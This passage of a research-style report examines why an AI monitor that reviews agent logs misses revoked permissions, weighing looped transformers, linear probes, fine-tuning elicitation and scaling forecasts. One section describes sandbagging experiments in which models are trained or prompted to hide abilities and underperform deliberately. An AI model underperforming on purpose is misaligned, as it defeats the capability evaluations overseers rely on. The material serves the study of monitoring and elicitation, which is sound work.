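Prairie and colleagues found that the benefit of additional passes levelled off near the average number used in training. *ARLoop* (2026) reports no improvement in loss beyond the trained maximum of four passes, even after the researchers trained the few extra parameters that its design needs to run more.

Small networks trained on a single algorithm can do better. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to decide which points in a graph are connected, using three passes and chains of four points. The network solved chains of 16 points with six passes, but failed with too few or too many passes. Each pass spreads information about connections further, but also amplifies a small error that eventually makes separate chains look connected.

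Success can also depend on the training run. On binary addition, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that some looped networks could add numbers far longer than those in training, while others with the same design failed just past the training length. A test with one seed could therefore miss a solution that the looped design can learn.

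The company cannot test the effect of depth just by running its existing monitor's layers several times. When Marchenko and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B, the later passes gave worse predictions than the first, even with further training. They fixed this by adding one learned number, used to mix the original tokens back in before each later pass. After further training that used under 1 percent of the original compute, the looped model did better on most benchmarks than a plain Qwen3-1.7B trained on the same additional text. The looped model also had a separate output layer that added 311 million trainable parameters, so the parameter counts did not match.

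### More depth or easier training?

When a looped model beats a plain model of equal depth, depth cannot fully explain the difference. A 12-layer network whose weights repeat those of a three-layer network four times would behave exactly like the three-layer network looped four times. The 12-layer network in the arithmetic task therefore had the capacity to reach the looped model's 92.2 percent, but it scored 34.8 percent after training. Sharing weights probably made the right solution easier to find, because the task repeats the same operation and the looped network only has to learn it once.

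*CHASE* (Yu, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference with Mamba layers. On the same task, four layers scored 7.5 percent when run once and 99.4 percent when run six times, while 24 separate layers scored 37.5 percent.

Plain models can gain some of this advantage from a change in training. Saunshi and colleagues trained the 24-layer model with a penalty for differences between successive blocks of layers. Its score on primitives rose from 47.5 to 57.2, while its depth and parameter count stayed the same and its overall loss barely changed. Kapl and colleagues began with a shallow network and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers during training. The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 48.0 on primitives, compared with 34.6 for an ordinary model of the same shape, and used about 80 percent as much training compute.

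The company therefore needs all three models to interpret the result. If the shallow monitor misses the revoked permissions, the table gives the most likely explanation for each combination of results from the other two models, provided several seeds agree.

| Looped monitor | Deep plain monitor | What the shallow monitor probably lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Sequential computation |
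| Succeeds | Fails | Sequential computation, which training uses well only when layers share weights |
| Fails | Succeeds | Distinct parameters, for storage or for steps that differ from one another |
| Fails | Fails | Relevant examples, a suitable kind of layer or still more depth |

If both succeed, a larger monitor in the same family should help as long as it has more layers, but one that is only wider may still fail. In theory, the number of passes needed to track a series of updates grows only with the logarithm of the length of the series, so a few extra layers could make a large difference. Written reasoning also adds sequential steps without changing the weights.

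If only the looped monitor succeeds, buying a deeper model from the same family is riskier. That model could represent the solution, but the usual training might never produce it. The company could then try the penalty or adding layers gradually before paying for more parameters.

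## If a probe finds the missed information, what follows?

A probe takes much less compute than comparing looped and plain models, which requires several new training runs, because it works on the monitor the company already has. The company runs the monitor on logs with and without a violation and saves its internal state at one layer, just before it answers. In Llama-2-7B, for example, this state is a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a violation if the total is high enough. Training changes only the probe's weights. If the probe detects revoked permissions that the monitor missed, the monitor's internal state probably contained the information needed to detect them.

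The test logs should be of a different kind from the training logs. Otherwise the probe may simply memorise which log templates contain violations.

### A model that always says yes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tested Qwen3-0.6B on 1,200 items, each asking whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The items covered 30 patterns of deduction, each applied to 20 subjects. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES to every item, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent.

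The researchers trained a linear probe on 29 of the 30 patterns, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each pattern. The probe's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.96, which means that a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a 96% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUC measures only the ranking, so it does not depend on where the threshold is.

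They then used the logit margin, here the score for YES minus the score for NO, to measure how much of this information reached the answer. The margin alone had an AUC of 0.89, so Qwen3-0.6B usually gave valid conclusions higher margins than invalid ones. But if the model has to choose between the two answers, it says YES whenever the margin is above zero, and all 1,200 margins were positive. Their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

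Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. The researchers fitted the threshold on 29 patterns and tested it on the remaining one, as they had done with the probe. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, but that requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

No threshold could do much better. If the margins of valid and invalid items follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 80 percent. The probe's AUC of 0.964 corresponds to a maximum of about 90 percent, which the probe achieved.

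### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

The paper distinguishes three reasons why a model's answers may contain no information about the correct verdict. The AUCs of the margin and of a probe are enough to tell them apart.

| Reason | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated: the scores rank the cases well, but the threshold is in the wrong place | High | High | A new threshold, or a prompt that shifts the scores |
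| Concealed: the model computes the verdict, but it does not reach the scores | Near 0.5 | High | Reading or changing the internal states |
| Absent: the probe finds no verdict | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Nothing that only changes how the answer is read out |

A model can have more than one of these problems. Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, but the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's, so a small part of the information was concealed.

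If the threshold is the main problem, worked examples in the prompt should help by shifting the margins rather than by improving the ranking. In a test with four examples, the average margin dropped from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 82 percent, while the AUC hardly changed (0.880 without examples, 0.893 with them). The order of individual items also changed somewhat, so the examples did slightly more than shift the threshold. Letting the model reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90 percent. No threshold on the original margins could achieve that, so the reasoning probably added computation.

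Changing the prompt's wording also shifts the margins. Across five models and 90 combinations of wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero. Beyond about two standard deviations, accuracy was close to 50 percent, however well the model ranked the items. A threshold fitted for one wording gave 77 to 83 percent accuracy with wordings that had similar margins, but 63 to 75 percent where the margins differed by two standard deviations. The company would have to refit the threshold whenever it changed the monitor's prompt.

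Some failures fit none of the three descriptions. When models had to answer with arbitrary letters, B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one, Qwen3-4B's margin AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. Moving the threshold cannot fix this because the ranking is almost perfectly backwards, but swapping the two letters would raise the AUC to 0.97.

The researchers found an example of absence in a second task. An ant starts at a fixed point and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the model could not tell from the stated position alone whether it was correct. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

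| Length of path | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Probe AUC without the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4–6 moves | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The model seems to have computed part of the answer on the short paths, but the probe found almost nothing on the longer ones. The order of the moves does not affect where the ant ends up, so this is not the hard kind of state tracking from the shell game. That means the theorem about fixed-depth transformers does not explain the failure.

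### Did the probe work out the answer itself?

An internal state contains a lot of information about the input, so a sufficiently flexible probe could use it to solve the task itself. The probe's success would then not be evidence of what the model had computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an older recurrent language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising them.

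| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The large network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe has exploited spurious features.

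A control task with random tags tests memory more than reasoning. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for that task is therefore pure memorisation. A probe that memorises badly could still compare two permission names by itself, so high selectivity does not fully answer the objection.

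Comparing layers is another check. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct result. They chose 800 sums so that the model got half wrong. In the last layers, several kinds of probe were right more than 90 percent of the time, so they must have found the correct digit for at least about 80 percent of the sums the model got wrong.

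At layer 5, probes could read the digits of the two original numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy, but they could not reliably predict the result until much later layers. If the probes had been doing the addition themselves, they should have been able to predict the result from the early layers. But later layers might arrange the digits in a way that makes them easier to add. Sun and colleagues suggest that the probes probably refined partial, noisy information about the result instead of reading off a finished answer.

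Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar pattern on the deduction task. The probe's AUC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4, even though the words of the premises and conclusion were available from the start. The AUC levelled off at about 0.95 from layer 16.

### Clues in the text

A probe can also pick up clues that are visible in the text. When the researchers removed the premises from the deduction task, the probe still had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 with the premises. Many of the wrong conclusions were negated sentences, which often sound implausible on their own. Better evidence comes from 46 wrong conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones in different roles. For these, the AUC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so the probe must have relied on information about how the conclusion related to the premises.

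This problem is worse when models write their own answers. In another experiment, the researchers asked models to write the conclusion and then predicted whether it was correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier that used ten visible features, such as the answer's length and format, had an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Incorrect answers were often fragments, so the classifier could identify them by their appearance.

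For the company, the word "revoked" could be such a clue. If only the logs with violations contain it, a probe that merely detects the word will look successful. To avoid this, each log with a violation should have a matching log in which someone revokes a different permission. The probe then has to connect the revocation with the permission later used.

### Information the model does not use

A model may compute the information without using it in its answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in an image-recognition transformer they had trained to count objects. They copied part of the internal state from one image's run into another's and checked whether the count changed. In the last layers, a probe could read the total from the states at the objects' positions with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying those states had no effect. In the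 middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, yet copying the states could change the answer. The study covers only one model and 20 pairs of images, but it shows that a probe's accuracy can overstate or understate how much a state affects the answer.

How researchers fit a probe can also determine whether it finds information that the model uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain this with a formula for the weight that a linear probe gives to one direction in the internal state:

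w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

Here c is the covariance between the state's position along that direction and the quantity the probe predicts, σ² is the state's variance along the direction, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty (λ = 0), even a tiny chance covariance produces a large weight if the state hardly varies along the direction. The probe can predict well by relying on many such directions, even though changing the state along them has almost no effect on the model.

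Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with people's birth years. They replaced one person's position along the probe's direction with that of someone born in another decade, then checked whether the model's prediction moved to that decade. The table compares the errors for an ordinary probe, a probe with a penalty, and a direction they chose directly for its effect on the output.

| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the replacement |
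|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction chosen for its effect | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The error without any replacement was also 13.7, so replacing the direction found by the most accurate probe made no difference. Part of that probe's accuracy probably came from overfitting, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same 8,000 names. They also picked the penalty that gave the best result after the replacement, which favours the second probe. The company can run the same test by transferring the probe's direction from a log with a violation to one without, and checking whether the monitor's verdict changes.

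A probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, using prompts that told the model to answer factual questions wrongly. They split the model's internal states into 16,384 features and removed 16 at a time. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the answer changed 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that mattered mainly to the probe and 1 percent for random features. Nearly all the changes in the first group were from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve, so information can affect an answer without being enough to correct it.

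Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, corrected many answers. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. They then adjusted the model's internal state so that the second probe's scores matched the first's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 56.7 to 73.5 percent, close to the first probe's 76.3 percent. Qwen2.5 7B improved only from 58.8 to 64.1 percent, although its probe reached 80.1 percent.

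This shows that the later layers can use the probe's output once someone inserts it in the right place. It does not show how much of the improvement required access to internal states. Park and colleagues suggest that models tend to give definite answers even when they should not. Shifting the scores might reduce this tendency, as it did the bias towards YES, so the company should try a new threshold before editing internal states.

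Telling a model that it may have made a mistake often doesn't lead it to fix the mistake. Sun and colleagues used a probe to find wrong steps in written arithmetic and prompted Gemma 2 2B to redo them. The probe correctly identified 178 wrong steps, but even with the best prompt, the model fixed only 12 percent of them.

### Hidden knowledge of facts

The gap between a model's internal information and its answers may be much larger for remembered facts than for the deduction task. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one and counting how often the correct answer gets the higher score. They compare scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a linear probe. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe scores the correct answer higher more often than any output-based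 method does.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Two correct answers and four incorrect ones made eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would write them put the correct answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

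The researchers repeated this for about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. On average, the probe's score was 40 percent higher than the best score based on the output. The difference was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 attempts.

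A misplaced threshold cannot explain these results, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. However, the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled answers to the same types of question, while the output-based scores used no such training. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Adding the correct answer to the list whenever the model had not produced it would have raised accuracy to 32.0 percent. Much of the hidden knowledge was therefore of no use without a way to get the model to produce the answer.

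### Does the gap close with scale?

The deduction experiment also included larger Qwen3 models. In the third row of the table, the model can answer only YES or NO, while in the fourth it can write anything.

| Measurement | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy, YES or NO only | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
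| Accuracy, free-form answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

The probe's AUC stopped improving at 4 billion parameters, although a score of 0.989 leaves little room to improve. Free-form accuracy fell at 8 billion because 113 of the 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Of the rest, 93.7 percent were correct. Using the margin with a fitted threshold gave 94.2 percent accuracy. A company that looked only at free-form answers might conclude that the larger model was worse at deduction, when it had mostly become worse at following the answer format.

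The small model's failure was a parametric limit by the definition used here, because a larger model in the same family did not have it. But the small model had already computed most of the verdicts. Changing one number would have recovered much of the lost accuracy without any extra parameters.

Larger models do not always make full use of the information they contain. On TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues' probe beat Qwen3 4B by 22 percentage points and Qwen3 14B by 14, so the gap narrowed but remained. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the gap narrows with size in the OLMo 2 family. On questions about web text from the models' training data, the models' accuracy rose from 70.1 percent at 7 billion parameters to 80.2 percent at 32 billion. But the probe's score fell from 83.3 to 78.3, so not all of the narrowing came from better use of internal information.

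Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied the same question without probes. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that led up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer four separate questions about it. The share of facts not stored fell from 85 percent in Gemma 3 1B to 23 percent in Gemma 3 27B. In larger models, more of the failures involved facts that the models had stored but could not recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without written reasoning they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third. With reasoning, such models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

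If a probe finds the revoked permissions and the result passes the checks for clues and overly flexible probes, the monitor's architecture can probably compute the verdict, at least for logs of the length tested. Whether a larger monitor would report the violation depends on why the current one does not. If the current one learned from the labels of reviewers who overlooked revoked permissions, a larger version trained on the same labels would still answer "no violation", however clearly its internal states distinguished revoked permissions from valid ones. In that case, correcting the labels would help more than adding parameters.

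### When the probe finds nothing

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be in a form that the probe cannot detect. In the addition experiment, a probe that had to place the ten digits along a straight line failed at every layer. Gemma 2 2B seems to arrange the digits in a circle, with 9 next to 0. On the same states, a probe that measured the angle and one with a separate set of weights for each digit were both more than 90 percent accurate.

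A probe can also give wrong results because of the cases it was trained on. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a truth probe had an AUC of 0.006 on a model trained to deceive, while a probe fitted on a broader set of cases scored 1.000 on the same internal states.

The company should first test the probing method on something the monitor can already do. If the monitor reliably flags permissions that nobody granted but the probe cannot detect them, the problem is with the probe. The company should also probe several layers and positions. Fine-tuning the monitor on a few examples is another way to look for unused information, and it does not require knowing where in the network to look.

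Even if the information really is absent, that finding applies only to the model tested. On the maze task, Qwen3-0.6B's margin had an AUC of 0.59 at best. Qwen3-1.7B's margin reached 0.80, and a new threshold raised the model's accuracy from 52.5 to 70.9 percent. Both models have 28 layers, so the larger one did not need more depth to compute what the smaller one could not.

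## Do fine-tuning and prompting uncover an ability or supply it?

Researchers can use fine-tuning and prompting to test for an unused ability through a model's answers, without access to its internal states. Suppose the company fine-tunes its 16-billion-parameter monitor on 50 logs, half of them with a revoked permission, and the monitor then catches the violations in new logs. Its parameter count and architecture were therefore sufficient, at least for logs of that kind and length.

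This holds whether the monitor could already recognise revoked permissions or learned to do so from the 50 logs. The difference still matters to the company. If the monitor already had the ability, a better prompt might also get it to recognise related violations. If it learned the ability from the logs, the company may have to train it again for each new kind of violation.

If fine-tuning fixes the monitor without changing its size, we also still don't know what a larger monitor would do. The 256-billion-parameter version might catch revoked permissions without fine-tuning, so the failure could be a parametric limit even if fine-tuning fixes it with less compute than scaling up.

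### Was the ability there before the training?

The number of examples is one clue to whether the model already had the ability. Fifty yes-or-no labels contain at most 50 bits of information, which is probably too little to teach a complicated procedure from scratch, but enough to select one the model already has. It is also enough to select a shortcut, since picking one cue out of a thousand, such as the word "revoked", takes only about 10 bits. Worked examples in a prompt can also help just by moving the model's threshold between yes and no, as they did for Qwen3-0.6B.

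The company can check for shortcuts by testing the monitor on cases unlike the training examples. If it fine-tunes on logs about database permissions, it can test on longer, differently worded logs about building access. Success on those logs would be hard to explain by a memorised cue. Fine-tuning might still have taught the ability, because a model can learn a general rule from examples, but that is less likely when the examples are few and all of one kind.

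A control model gives more direct evidence. It should resemble the monitor but lack the ability, such as an early checkpoint of the same training run or a model whose training text contained no permission logs. If the control learns just as much from the same 50 logs, the monitor probably learned the task from them too. If only the monitor improves, it must already have had something the control lacked, though this could be a better general understanding of text rather than the specific ability.

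In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) in effect ran many such controls by fine-tuning checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on several tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. The weakest checkpoints still scored near the bottom after fine-tuning, so the examples were not enough to teach these tasks to every model. Their scores did rise slightly, which the researchers attribute to the models learning trivial things, such as how often each answer is correct. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6 percent. A small gain after fine-tuning therefore means little unless the company knows how much a model without the ability would gain.

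### Models with a known hidden ability

Elicitation can also fail when the model has the ability. To find out how often this happens, researchers train models to hide an ability. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested two Mistral models trained to answer correctly only when the prompt contained a password. It also tested two "circuit-broken" versions, which had extra training meant to make the ability harder to recover. The table shows accuracy without the password. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small number of added weights. The ± figures show the spread over five runs.

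| Model | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 39.2 ± 11.9% | 28.2 ± 17.1% |
| Password-locked, instruct | 51.4% | 21.5 ± 11.0% | 17.8 ± 4.2% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 55.2 ± 5.2% | 58.4 ± 2.3% |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 28.1% | 34.0 ± 10.6% | 29.4 ± 10.7% |

Each model's best result is a lower bound on what it could do. The password-locked instruct model could answer at least half of the questions, but someone who tried only fine-tuning would have estimated its ability at about 20 percent. With the circuit-broken base model, the prompt failed instead. The model scored 26.8 percent, which is close to guessing if these questions had four options, like those in the paper's main benchmarks.

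In another experiment, the models had no special training, and a prompt told them to do badly. We know their weights contained the ability because the same models answered well when asked to. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, with fine-tuning on only four examples.

| Model | Told to do badly | With five examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 24% | 16% | 68 ± 9% |
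| Qwen3 32B | 27% | 73% | 64 ± 19% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47% | 51% | 62 ± 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (LoRA) | 17% | 20% | 74 ± 12% |

Worked examples recovered a great deal in Qwen3 and almost nothing in Llama and GPT-OSS, and they lowered Mistral's score. Fine-tuning was more dependable on average, but a single run could be far from typical. With 16 examples instead of four, Qwen3's average rose to 74 percent and the spread shrank from 19 points to 2. A company that fine-tunes once on a few logs could miss an ability that a second run would reveal.

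Suppose the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its monitor has the ability, and that its test would reveal the ability 60 percent of the time if the monitor has it. One failed test should lower the company's estimate only to 29 percent, and a second failure with an independent method should lower it to 14 percent. Real methods are not fully independent, but the prompt and fine-tuning failed on different models in the first table, so trying both is worthwhile.

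These recovery rates may not apply to an ordinary blind spot. As far as anyone knows, nobody tried to suppress an ability in the company's monitor, and an ability that wasn't suppressed could be easier to elicit. The experiments still show that failing to elicit an ability doesn't prove the model lacks it.

### Fine-tuning as a forecast

Fine-tuning can also help predict when larger models will succeed on their own. On many tests, models score at the level of guessing until their overall loss falls below some threshold, and then they improve. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning moves this threshold to weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They describe the score with a line that is flat and then rises:

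score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, E is the loss at which improvement begins, B is the starting score and A is the slope. The threshold depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted all the constants together. They then reduced D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the threshold for a model without fine-tuning. None of the 3-billion checkpoints did appreciably better than guessing on the four tests without fine-tuning, so the researchers were forecasting an improvement they had not yet seen in those checkpoints. They checked the forecast against larger models.

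The predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one on all four tests. The researchers left out the better checkpoints and measured how far ahead the method could predict.

| Test | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

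Going from 64 to 256 billion parameters with the same training text takes four times the compute, which is at the edge of this range. If the text also grows fourfold, training takes 16 times the compute, well outside the range.

An error of 0.1 nats is also large in terms of model size. In a further experiment, the researchers predicted that Llama 2 would start to solve the difficult programming problems in the APPS benchmark at a loss 0.15 nats below that of its 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. By that estimate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in size. Nobody could check the APPS forecast, because Meta never released a Llama 2 that large.

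The method predicts a threshold in loss, not in number of parameters. Models of different sizes with the same loss behaved alike, both before and after fine-tuning, so in these experiments a smaller model could cross the threshold by training on more text. A successful forecast for revoked permissions would give the company reason to expect the blind spot to close with further training at scale, but it would not show that the monitor had too few parameters. The forecast also requires some fine-tuned checkpoints to succeed at the task. If fine-tuning has no effect on any of them, there is no shift to extrapolate, and the company learns little about whether the limit is architectural.

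Later work treats the method's short range as its main weakness. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the method cannot forecast abilities in models orders of magnitude larger. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists it beside several alternatives, including PassUntil, which measures success rates so small that an ordinary test would record them as zero. PassUntil could suit a monitor that catches one violation in a thousand.

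Random variation between pretraining runs makes any such forecast less certain. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs of each Pythia model on simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated list of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned the repetition task, while others of the same size did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it, though at different points in training. Snell and colleagues fitted their forecasts to checkpoints from a single run of a 3-billion-parameter model, and another run might have given a different threshold.

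### A multiplication task that ordinary training misses

Fine-tuning can fail even with tens of thousands of examples and a network that can represent the answer. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from random weights to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the product directly. A two-layer network trained on 80,800 examples got about 1 percent of the products right. It did no better after 60 passes through the data, and a 12-layer network had the same accuracy.

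The researchers then trained the same two-layer design with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, every training example contained the intermediate steps. For 12 × 34, these are 48 (12 × 4), 360 (12 × 30) and their sum, 408. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The finished network got 100 percent of the test products right without writing any intermediate steps.

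The two trained networks had the same number of layers and parameters and took the same input, so the architecture could clearly express four-digit multiplication. The ordinary training simply never found suitable weights. To see why, Bai and colleagues followed the loss on each digit of the product. Counting from the right, starting at zero, digit k depends on the sum

s_k = Σ a_i b_j, over all pairs with i + j = k

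plus whatever carries over from the digits before it. The last digit needs only one product of two digits. Digit 3 needs four products and a carry that depends on six more. With ordinary training, the network learned the digits at both ends of the answer, but its loss on the middle ones stopped falling. It had settled on a partial solution that small changes to the weights could not improve.

The successful network was organised differently from the one that failed. Its first layer computed products of single digits and stored them at various positions in the text, and its second layer collected the relevant ones. A linear probe could also read the running sum for each digit much more accurately from the successful network.

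This suggested a simpler remedy. The researchers kept the ordinary examples, without any written steps, but also trained two units in the upper layer to predict the running sum. The two-layer network then reached 99 percent accuracy.

The network could therefore represent a solution but had failed to learn it, and it did not need more parameters to do so. The evidence that more parameters would not have helped is weaker. Bai and colleagues tested only one larger network. They also cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters levelled off at 95 percent, which they count as a failure of scaling. But 95 percent is far above 1 percent, so unless that model's training explains the difference, a much larger network can apparently learn most of the task without the special signal.

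Fine-tuning on thousands of correct verdicts may therefore be the wrong test for the company to run. A log's final label, "violation" or "no violation", doesn't show which permissions were valid at each step. The company could also train the monitor to predict the current permissions after every entry, then remove this extra task when training ends. If that fixes the blind spot, the limit was in the training signal. Such training supplies an ability instead of uncovering one, but without enlarging the monitor.

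### Errors in a model's own text

Some failures disappear after a change too small to teach the model anything. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 open models the same wrong statement in two places, once in the user's message and once as the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. The mistakes ranged from 1 + 1 = 3 to wrong steps in long mathematical solutions. For this comparison, Tsui switched off the mode that lets some of the models, such as Qwen3, reason at length before answering.

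Tsui measures the difference with this formula:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's)

A value of zero means the model corrects an error equally often in its own text and in the user's message, and a value of one means it never corrects the error in its own text. The average over the 14 models was 0.645. The weights contained the knowledge needed to correct many of these errors, since the same weights corrected them in the user's message.

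Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. The table shows how often three Qwen3 models reached the right answer after an error in their own text, averaged over the test sets. The last column gives results for the same models in reasoning mode.

| Model | No cue | "Wait" | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 12% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |
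| Qwen3 235B | 33% | 86% | 88% |

With a one-word cue, the 14-billion-parameter model did better than the largest model did without it. Someone who saw only the results without the cue might conclude that the 14-billion-parameter model was too small.

"Wait" contains no information about the right answer, but it hints that something is wrong and makes the model continue writing where it might have stopped. All the test items contain an error, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the word would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. A company that adds such a cue to its monitor's prompt should count false alarms as well as correct detections.

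Tsui's explanation is that models rarely see corrections during their training as assistants. In five common collections of training examples, the typical answer contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Its blind spot fell from 83 to 9 percent on the trivial errors, from 97 to 35 percent on school mathematics and from 89 to 21 percent on harder mathematics.

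More than 98 percent of the fine-tuning examples came from non-mathematical sources, yet the model became better at correcting mathematics. This kind of transfer helps distinguish uncovering an ability from teaching it. The examples could have taught the model to check its work, though they could hardly have taught it the arithmetic it needed.

Another experiment involved no training. Tsui calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for errors in its own text and for errors in the user's, then shifted the states for its own errors toward those for the user's. In most cases this made corrections more frequent, even on test sets that were not used to calculate the shift. The shift was the same for every question, so it could not have supplied the answers. The word "Wait" hardly moved the internal states in this direction, which suggests that it works by a different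 mechanism.

Tsui inserted the errors behind the 64.5 percent figure, so it does not measure how models handle mistakes in ordinary use. When models were shown their own errors as if someone else had made them, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. A monitor that reads another model's log is already judging someone else's text, so this blind spot would matter mainly if the monitor made a mistake in its own notes and then relied on them.

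### The Illusion of Thinking dispute

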